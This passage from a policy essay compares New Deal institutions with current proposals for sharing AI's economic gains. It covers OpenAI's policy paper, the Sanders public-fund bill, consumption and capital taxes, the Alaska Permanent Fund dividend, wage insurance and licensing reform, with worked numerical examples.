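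Unions can still win concessions if they bargain before employers automate. In 1960 the West Coast dockworkers' union agreed to let employers mechanize the ports in return for $29 million, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed wages. The employers paid because they still needed the men to unload ships. Lawyers, doctors and developers would have to make a similar deal while AI still depends on them. But such deals mostly protect people who already have jobs, and young developers who cannot get hired have no employer to bargain with.

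The other New Deal tools have similar weaknesses. A higher minimum wage makes AI more attractive to employers, just as the handloom weavers' high pay encouraged factory owners to buy power looms. Social Security depends on a tax on wages. If workers' share of national income fell from 50% to 45% and the economy did not grow, the tax would bring in about a tenth less. Unemployment insurance works much better for people between jobs than for people whose profession is shrinking for good.

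Full employment did the most to reduce inequality in the 1940s, and it may be the hardest part to repeat. Ford's Willow Run plant near Detroit, which built bombers, employed about 42,000 people at its peak. The $8.2 billion data centers that Krugman describes employ at most 150 each. If AI can do most of the extra work in a boom, a surge in spending will raise wages less than it did in 1942. These limits apply only to the extent that AI replaces people. Hospitals still cannot find enough radiologists, and a union of radiologists would have plenty of bargaining power.

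### The New Deal in the AI debate

The most prominent comparison comes from OpenAI, which published a 13-page paper of policy ideas in April 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the ideas to the New Deal in an interview (Goldman 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a ‘New Deal’*). In a passage quoted by Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI credits the New Deal and the reforms of the early 20th century with adapting society to electricity, the combustion engine and mass production. The company calls for an even more ambitious response to AI that is more capable than people.

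This account makes the New Deal sound more like a plan for new technology than it was. Roosevelt was responding to a collapse in spending and employment, and the gains from mass production reached low-paid workers mostly after World War II began. The paper's claim that the New Deal built lasting institutions is better supported, since the National Labor Relations Board and Social Security still exist.

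OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes a larger role for taxes on capital, a public investment fund and portable benefits. The idea closest to the Wagner Act is to give workers "formal input" into how their employer uses AI. The Wagner Act went much further by obliging employers to bargain and punishing those who refused. OpenAI also suggests that companies turn productivity gains into higher pay or shorter hours, but a company that faces no union and no shortage of workers has little reason to do so.

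OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "early and exploratory" and says that the company had received more than 400 responses by June. Some critics doubt that OpenAI wants the ideas to become law. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote on X that changes this large will not simply emerge, and he called the paper cover for "regulatory nihilism". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed parts of it but pointed to Leading the Future, a political fund whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund has campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law. The lobbying is a fair reason to doubt OpenAI's commitment, but it does not make the ideas bad.

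Free-market critics object to using the New Deal as a model. *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI* (Nicastro 2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, praises the paper's proposals to loosen regulation but rejects its redistribution and central planning as old ideas that have failed. Pay in the 1940s does not support that claim. Farber and colleagues find no sign that stronger unions slowed the growth of state incomes, and low-paid workers made their largest gains in a heavily regulated economy. But that was also a war economy, which nobody would choose to repeat.

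Ro Khanna, the Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, wants something closer to the original New Deal. In *AI for the People*, Khanna (2026) proposes requiring every large company to bargain with its workers, so that they share AI's gains through higher pay, shared profits and shorter working weeks. He would also require human drivers in self-driving trucks, which would protect jobs, as does the rule that a doctor must sign a scan report. A Future Workforce Administration, named in the style of Roosevelt's agencies, would hire people for public work such as teaching and care for the elderly. The American Bazaar reports that he called for a "Second New Deal" in a graduation speech at Suffolk University.

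Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, models his plan on the Works Progress Administration, which employed more than eight million people between 1935 and 1943 to build roads, schools and parks. In The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), he proposes a tax on AI companies' computing and usage to pay for a similar program, large enough to replace jobs as fast as AI removes them. This part of the New Deal suits job losses from AI better than most, because the government can hire people whether or not companies need them. Such a program would also help graduates who have never had a job.

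Casar says the Works Progress Administration helped pull the country out of the Depression. It supported millions of families but did not end mass unemployment. At its peak in 1938 it employed about 3.3 million people, while some ten million were out of work. In 1940 nearly 10% of Americans who wanted a job still had none, even counting the agency's workers as employed. A modern version would also have to find suitable work for lawyers and programmers, though Roosevelt's agency employed writers, artists and researchers.

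Gardels, who edits the magazine Noema, argues instead that AI is separating the growth of wealth from jobs and wages, so people need a share in the companies. That would differ sharply from the New Deal, which taxed and regulated the owners of companies but gave workers almost no ownership.

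## Proposals to share the gains from AI

Unions, minimum wages and payroll taxes all depend on employers needing workers. Most new proposals aim to spread the gains from AI in other ways, by taxing spending or profits, giving the public shares in AI companies, helping displaced workers, or making professional services cheaper.

### Taxes when pay shrinks

*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) estimates that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor. Anton Korinek, who modeled the move to AGI with Suh, is also an unpaid member of Anthropic's economic advisory council. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, points out that most OECD countries tax labor more heavily than capital, so economic growth from AI may not raise as much revenue as governments expect.

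Long (2026) argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* that the threat AI poses to tax revenue is overstated and that governments should not change their taxes because of it. Simple examples support this view. Suppose a country taxes income from labor at 30% and income from capital at 15%. If labor's share of national income falls from 60% to 54%, tax revenue falls from 24% of national income to about 23%. But if AI also raises national income by 10%, the government still collects about 6% more than before. Labor's share has fallen by about another percentage point since the article appeared in May, though AI may not be the reason.

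A much larger fall would be harder to manage. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) calculate the most that a tax on wages can raise:

maximum revenue ÷ output = λ ÷ (1 + ε × λ)

Here λ is the labor share and ε measures how much less people work when a tax cuts their pay. If ε is 0.5, the most a wage tax can raise is 46% of output when the labor share is 60%, 26% when it is 30%, and under 10% when it is 10%. All American taxes together now raise about 25% of GDP. With a labor share of 30%, a wage tax could barely match that, and its rate would have to be 87%.

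Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption, because owners of capital also spend money. Replacing every American tax with a consumption tax would raise prices by about 37.5%. Someone with $1 million in savings could then buy only what about $727,000 buys now, so the tax would reach existing wealth as well as wages. It would not discourage investment, because the rate would be the same whether people spend their money now or later.

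The usual objection to a tax on spending is that it hits poorer families hardest, because they spend nearly everything they earn. Governments can fix this by paying out the revenue in equal amounts. Under a 25% tax, a family that buys $40,000 of goods a year pays $10,000, and one that buys $400,000 of goods pays $100,000. If the government splits the $110,000 equally between them, the first family ends up $45,000 ahead and the second $45,000 behind.

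A consumption tax works badly on people so rich that they reinvest almost everything. Korinek and Lockwood think it could fail completely if AI systems did nearly all the work and most of the returns went into more machines. In that case, they would tax the capital itself. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking too much now leaves less to harvest later. In their simplest model, the best tax is about 4% of AI capital a year, the rate at which people typically discount the future. With other standard assumptions, it is about 11%.

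### Taxing the machines

A tax on robots or computing power can prevent useful automation. Suppose a hospital can pay a person $50 to process a form or pay $45 for AI to do it. A $10 tax on the AI raises its price to $55, so the hospital pays the person instead. It spends $5 more than it would have without the tax, and the government collects nothing.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax what households buy but exempt AI that businesses use to produce other goods and services. A family would pay tax on its chatbot subscription. A law firm would pay no tax on the AI it uses to draft a will, but its client would pay tax on the will. Some proposals would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that suppliers count to measure and bill the use of their models. Korinek and Lockwood accept token taxes if they exempt the same business use.

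Taxing rents is much better than taxing machines. In the earlier example, the only supplier of AI for wills charges $800 and makes a profit of $790. A 50% tax on that profit gives the government $395 and leaves the supplier with $395. The supplier's most profitable price is still $800, so the tax doesn't make AI more expensive.

In practice, it is hard to tell rents from rewards for risk. Suppose investors put $100 million into each of ten AI startups. Nine fail and the tenth is worth $1.2 billion. The winner is worth 12 times what they paid for it, but the investors have made only 20% overall. A 50% tax on the winner's gain would leave them with $650 million of the $1 billion they invested. If they could deduct the nine losses, they would pay $100 million in tax and still make 10%. Korinek and Lockwood favor treating gains and losses equally but concede that this is hard to achieve.

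Economists still support taxes on machines in some circumstances. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research that supports a temporary robot tax while displaced workers cannot easily move to other jobs. It also cites a study that supports subsidizing robots when they are new and taxing them once they are cheap and inequality has grown. A tax can also encourage companies to develop tools that help workers instead of replacing them, but this stops working once people's labor has lost most of its value.

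The tax system may already favor machines. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labor at more than 25% and equipment and software at around 5%. Suppose the hospital's AI costs $55 instead of $45. A 30% tax on wages raises the cost of the person from $50 to $65, while a 5% tax on AI raises its cost from $55 to about $58, so the hospital chooses the AI even though it uses more resources. In this case, a higher tax on machines or a lower one on wages would prevent wasteful automation.

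### Taxing AI's builders or its monopolists

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model which taxes could compensate the workers AI replaces. In their model, AI is a product of human work. It competes with some workers, such as customer service staff and routine coders, while those who build it, such as machine learning engineers, earn more as it improves.

The table applies the model's formulas to equal numbers of both kinds of worker, all earning $50,000 when firms start to use AI.

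| AI productivity | Replaced worker's pay | AI builder's pay | Tax on builders that restores $50,000 | Tax on builders that equalizes pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (firms start to use AI) | $50,000 | $50,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | $25,000 | $100,000 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 9 | $16,700 | $150,000 | 22% | 44% |

A tax meant only to protect the replaced workers' old pay rises and then falls, because the builders' pay eventually grows much faster than the replaced workers' losses. A tax meant to share the gains equally keeps rising.

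When a single company sells AI, it raises the price, slows adoption and keeps part of the gain as profit. Early on, that profit is too small to compensate the replaced workers, so the government also has to tax the builders. In the simulation, a tax on profit is enough by itself only once AI is about six times as productive as when firms began to use it. Jackson and Kanik find that restoring competition, for example with a price cap, leaves workers better off after taxes and transfers than a partial tax on the monopolist's profit does.

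The main weakness of the model is its assumption that everyone works the same hours whatever the tax. Real engineers could work less or move abroad. The required tax also rises with the number of replaced workers per builder, and clerks and coders greatly outnumber AI researchers, so a tax on the builders' salaries alone could not support all the replaced workers. But the result about timing is useful, because it suggests that governments should not count on AI profits to pay for the first wave of job losses.

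Some of the people who would pay such taxes say they expect them. Jackson and Kanik quote Amodei as saying in 2025 that "it's going to involve taxes on people like me".

### A public share in AI companies

A government could own part of the AI companies instead of taxing their profits every year. A bill by Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, reported on June 18, 2026, would do this. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) describes a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, paid in shares. A new public fund would hold the shares and pay dividends to the public. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) adds that some of the money would go to housing and other public needs.

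The fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and a payout of 5% a year would give everyone in the country $1,000, according to McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*. That amounts to $350 billion a year for 350 million people. The size of fund needed for any other payment is

fund = payment per person × number of people ÷ payout rate

The median full-time American worker earns a little over $60,000 a year. Using $60,000 as a round figure gives:

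| Share of a median wage | Yearly payment per person | Fund needed at a 5% payout |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | $1,000 | $7 trillion |
| 10% | $6,000 | $42 trillion |
| 25% | $15,000 | $105 trillion |
| 50% | $30,000 | $210 trillion |

Half the shares in today's leading AI companies cannot replace a salary for everyone. Paying everyone half the median wage would cost $10.5 trillion a year, about twice the current profits of all American corporations. But even 10% of the median wage per person would make a real difference to a family of four, which would get four payments.

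The fund could pay each recipient much more if it paid only people who had lost work. With $350 billion a year, it could give $30,000 to almost 12 million people, slightly more than the number of lost jobs that the economists in the forecasting survey attribute to rapid AI progress. The government would then have to decide who had lost a job to AI, and people could lose the payment by finding work.

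The dividend also depends on the companies being able to pay it. Many AI companies reinvest all their money or operate at a loss, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise cash, and large sales would lower the share price.

The proposal also faces legal and economic objections. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) covers an August report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. The report warns that companies or shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer as unconstitutional. Investors might also fear a second "one-time" tax. If a $100 investment should be worth $115 in a year, a 20% chance that the government will take half lowers its expected value to $103.50, and many investors would put their money elsewhere.

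The government could avoid this problem by buying shares at the market price, but it would gain much less. If it borrowed $7 trillion at 4% and earned 5%, it would have $70 billion a year after interest, or $200 per person. It could also ask for shares in return for public support. Syed and colleagues propose that companies hand over 1–5% of their equity when they receive major research grants, public computing power or government contracts. In August 2025 the federal government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel by converting grants into shares.

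Under the Sanders bill, a seven-member commission would run the fund, with voting rights and seats on company boards. That could let the public influence how companies use AI, but it would also make the government both owner and regulator of AI suppliers. The fund would earn most when suppliers face little competition and charge high prices. In the will example, the public would then receive a dividend from the same $800 fee that clients pay.

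### The Alaska Permanent Fund

Alaska has the best-known working example of a public fund that pays everyone. In the 1970s the state earned nearly $900 million from oil, and legislators spent it quickly, so voters created a fund to save part of the revenue. The constitution requires at least 25% of mineral royalties and similar income to go into the fund, and state law raises the share of royalties to 50% for leases issued after 1979, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*.

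The Alaska Permanent Fund, worth $91.9 billion in June 2026, now depends far more on financial markets than on oil. In the year to that date, it made $10.1 billion on its investments and received $535 million from royalties (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal*, 2026).

State law lets legislators withdraw up to 5% of the fund's average value over five earlier years, which protects the budget from sudden market falls. The average for the current fiscal year is $79.9 billion, which allows a withdrawal of about $4.0 billion. These withdrawals supply more than 66% of the state's general revenue, and legislators have to divide the money between the dividend and schools, police and other services.

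Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend has been losing out in budget negotiations, where the legislature has set the amount since 2017 (Petersburg Pilot, *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3*, 2024). In 2025 the governor proposed about $3,900 a person and lawmakers approved $1,000, the smallest payment ever after inflation (KMXT, *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025). The 2026 payment was $1,200, but $200 of that was extra money from high oil prices (Sabbatini, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, 2026). More than 600,000 people received it, so the basic dividend uses only about 15% of the withdrawal from the fund.

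Alaska's fund holds roughly $150,000 for each recipient, while Sanders's fund would hold about $20,000 per person. If Congress paid out as small a share in dividends as Alaska's legislature does, Americans would get much less than $1,000. A federal law could set the share that goes to dividends, though a later Congress could change it.

### What the dividend does to work and poverty

*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) tests the common fear that people with a guaranteed income will stop working. It compares Alaska, which paid its first dividend in 1982, with a weighted mix of other states that resembled it before then. The paper finds no effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%.

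Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected the extra income from Alaska's dividend to lower employment by about 1.7 percentage points, and people spending that income to raise it by about 1 point. They suggest that local spending made up for the people who worked less. That effect may be weaker for a national AI fund. Much of Alaska's dividend comes from investments elsewhere, so it brings new money into the state. A national fund would mostly move money from American shareholders to other Americans, though this could still raise spending because poorer people usually spend more of what they receive.

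The average Alaskan family received about $3,900 a year, which few people could live on. The study is therefore good evidence that a small universal payment does not lead large numbers of people to stop working, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of a payment of $30,000 per person.

There is strong evidence that Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend reduces poverty, even though the sum is small. *New report from ISER analyzes how PFDs reduce poverty in Alaska* (Saport, 2017) reports an estimate that dividends lifted about 25,000 people out of poverty in 2015, when each person received $2,072. *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (Berman, 2024) estimates that the dividend lowers poverty among rural Indigenous Alaskans from 28% to less than 22%, and that up to 50% more children would be poor without it. The effect has weakened since 2000 as inflation has eroded the dividend's value.

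The dividend has done little to narrow the gap between rich and poor. *A rising tide that lifts all boats* estimates that it lowered the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, by only 0.02. Equal payments help people at the bottom a great deal but barely change incomes at the top.

### Shares for every citizen

A government can also give shares to individuals and let them keep the returns, which stops legislators from spending the money on something else. Economists call this universal basic capital. The United States already has a small version. Under a July 2025 tax law, the Treasury deposits $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028, and the money goes into funds that hold American shares.

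At 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years. An account would need $60,000 to pay $3,000 a year, and reaching that by age 18 would take a deposit of about $25,000 at birth. With 3.6 million births a year, these deposits would cost $90 billion a year, much less than the dividend in the Sanders plan. But they would not help a lawyer or developer who loses a job in the next few years.

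People can also sell their shares too early. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many sold them cheaply to people who became very rich. Locking the accounts that hold the shares prevents this, but the owners then cannot use the money in an emergency.

### Help for displaced workers

Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues for targeted help because AI will affect some workers much more than others. One option is wage insurance. Unemployment benefits stop when someone takes a job, but wage insurance pays part of the difference if the new job pays less than the old one.

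The United States has tried wage insurance for people over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign trade. If their new job paid $50,000 or less, the government made up half of the lost pay, up to $10,000 over two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age cutoff. They found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and that the program paid for itself through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments. It stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022, when the law behind it expired.

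The $50,000 limit would have excluded most professionals. Without that limit and the $10,000 cap, a developer whose pay fell from $120,000 to $80,000 would receive $20,000 a year for two years. If a million new people qualified for that amount each year, the program would cost $40 billion a year. Two years may be enough for someone who can work their way up again, but not for someone whose profession is shrinking. Young people who have never had a job would get nothing, because they have no previous wage to insure.

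The evidence on retraining is mixed. Hyman studied the training program for workers displaced by trade, using differences in how often case investigators approved applications. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period. In a large randomized trial of the main federal job program, offering money for training produced no clear gain in earnings within 30 months, but individual help from staff did raise earnings. Programs that choose applicants carefully and train them for jobs in one industry have raised earnings by at least a tenth, but they mainly serve low-paid workers.

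Retraining also depends on having better-paid work to move into. In Jackson and Kanik's model, retraining replaced workers to build AI lets more people earn the higher wage, but the gap between the higher and lower wages does not change while firms are still adopting AI, because the price of AI sets that gap. If Amodei is right that AI will soon learn the new jobs too, retraining will help only briefly.

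Subsidies for firms that train beginners would reach the graduates whom wage insurance misses, but the subsidies would be expensive. In the earlier example, training one junior developer for three years costs a firm a net $255,000 once AI can do the routine work.

### Lower prices through licensing reform

Changing licensing rules can share the gains from AI without any tax or payment. If more people and companies are allowed to sell wills, debt advice or prescription renewals, competition can make them pass the savings from AI on to clients. This helps people who now go without a lawyer or doctor, including many who would gain little from a tax cut.

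The strongest objection is that clients cannot easily recognize bad work. Supervised trials such as Utah's are a reasonable way to address this, as long as the state publishes the results and can stop the trials. Professionals also have a fair complaint if they paid for years of training under rules that the state then abolishes. When the Australian state of New South Wales opened its taxi market to companies such as Uber, it added a one-dollar levy to rides to help compensate owners of taxi licenses. A small fee on AI legal or medical services could pay for wage insurance in the same way.

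### Plans by December 2026

Most plans that American politicians and AI companies had put forward by early December 2026 were still proposals. The table includes several discussed in earlier sections.

| Plan | Who is behind it | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Public fund with half the shares of the largest AI companies | Bernie Sanders | Bill, not passed |
| Tax on AI computing and usage to pay for public jobs | Greg Casar | Published proposal |
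| Bargaining at every large company and new public jobs | Ro Khanna | Published proposal |
| Higher taxes on capital and a public investment fund | OpenAI | Published ideas |
| Waivers from federal rules for AI developers | Ted Cruz | Bill, not passed |
| $1,000 in shares for each newborn | Congress and the Trump administration | Law since 2025 |
| State waivers for AI services | Utah | Law since 2024 |

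President Trump has also discussed government stakes with AI companies, but as of July no one had published any details, according to IANS.

Some AI companies and their founders have voluntarily promised to share their gains. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the rest to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it reorganized in 2025 and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company instead. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Pledges can raise a great deal of money, but the donors choose who receives it, and a company can change the terms before paying out anything, as OpenAI did with its cap.

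### Profits in one country, lost jobs in another

None of the American plans would pay displaced workers in other countries. Suppose a British law firm replaces $1 million worth of junior lawyers' work with AI from a company in California. Britain loses perhaps $300,000 in taxes on their pay. If the AI costs $200,000, the firm's profit rises by $800,000, and a 25% tax on that recovers $200,000. If the supplier is a monopolist that charges the full $1 million, Britain recovers nothing, and the profit arises in the United States or in whichever low-tax country the supplier books it.

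A consumption tax solves part of this problem because Britain can tax what British clients buy, wherever the supplier is. Countries can also tax foreign suppliers' sales, as Britain did in 2020 when it introduced a 2% tax on the revenue that search engines, social media and online marketplaces earn from British users. A similar tax on the AI in this example would raise only $20,000 and could provoke the supplier's government. Canada abandoned its digital services tax in 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Korinek and Lockwood therefore want countries to agree on common rules. Syed and colleagues suggest dividing the right to tax according to where people use the AI and where the supplier earns its revenue, though no one has tested this.

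Governments can also buy shares in foreign AI companies. Norway's public fund, which grew out of oil revenue, owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so Norwegians gain when American technology companies do. Countries that depend on call centers and outsourced programming have more jobs to lose to AI, but most have no such fund and little money to start one.
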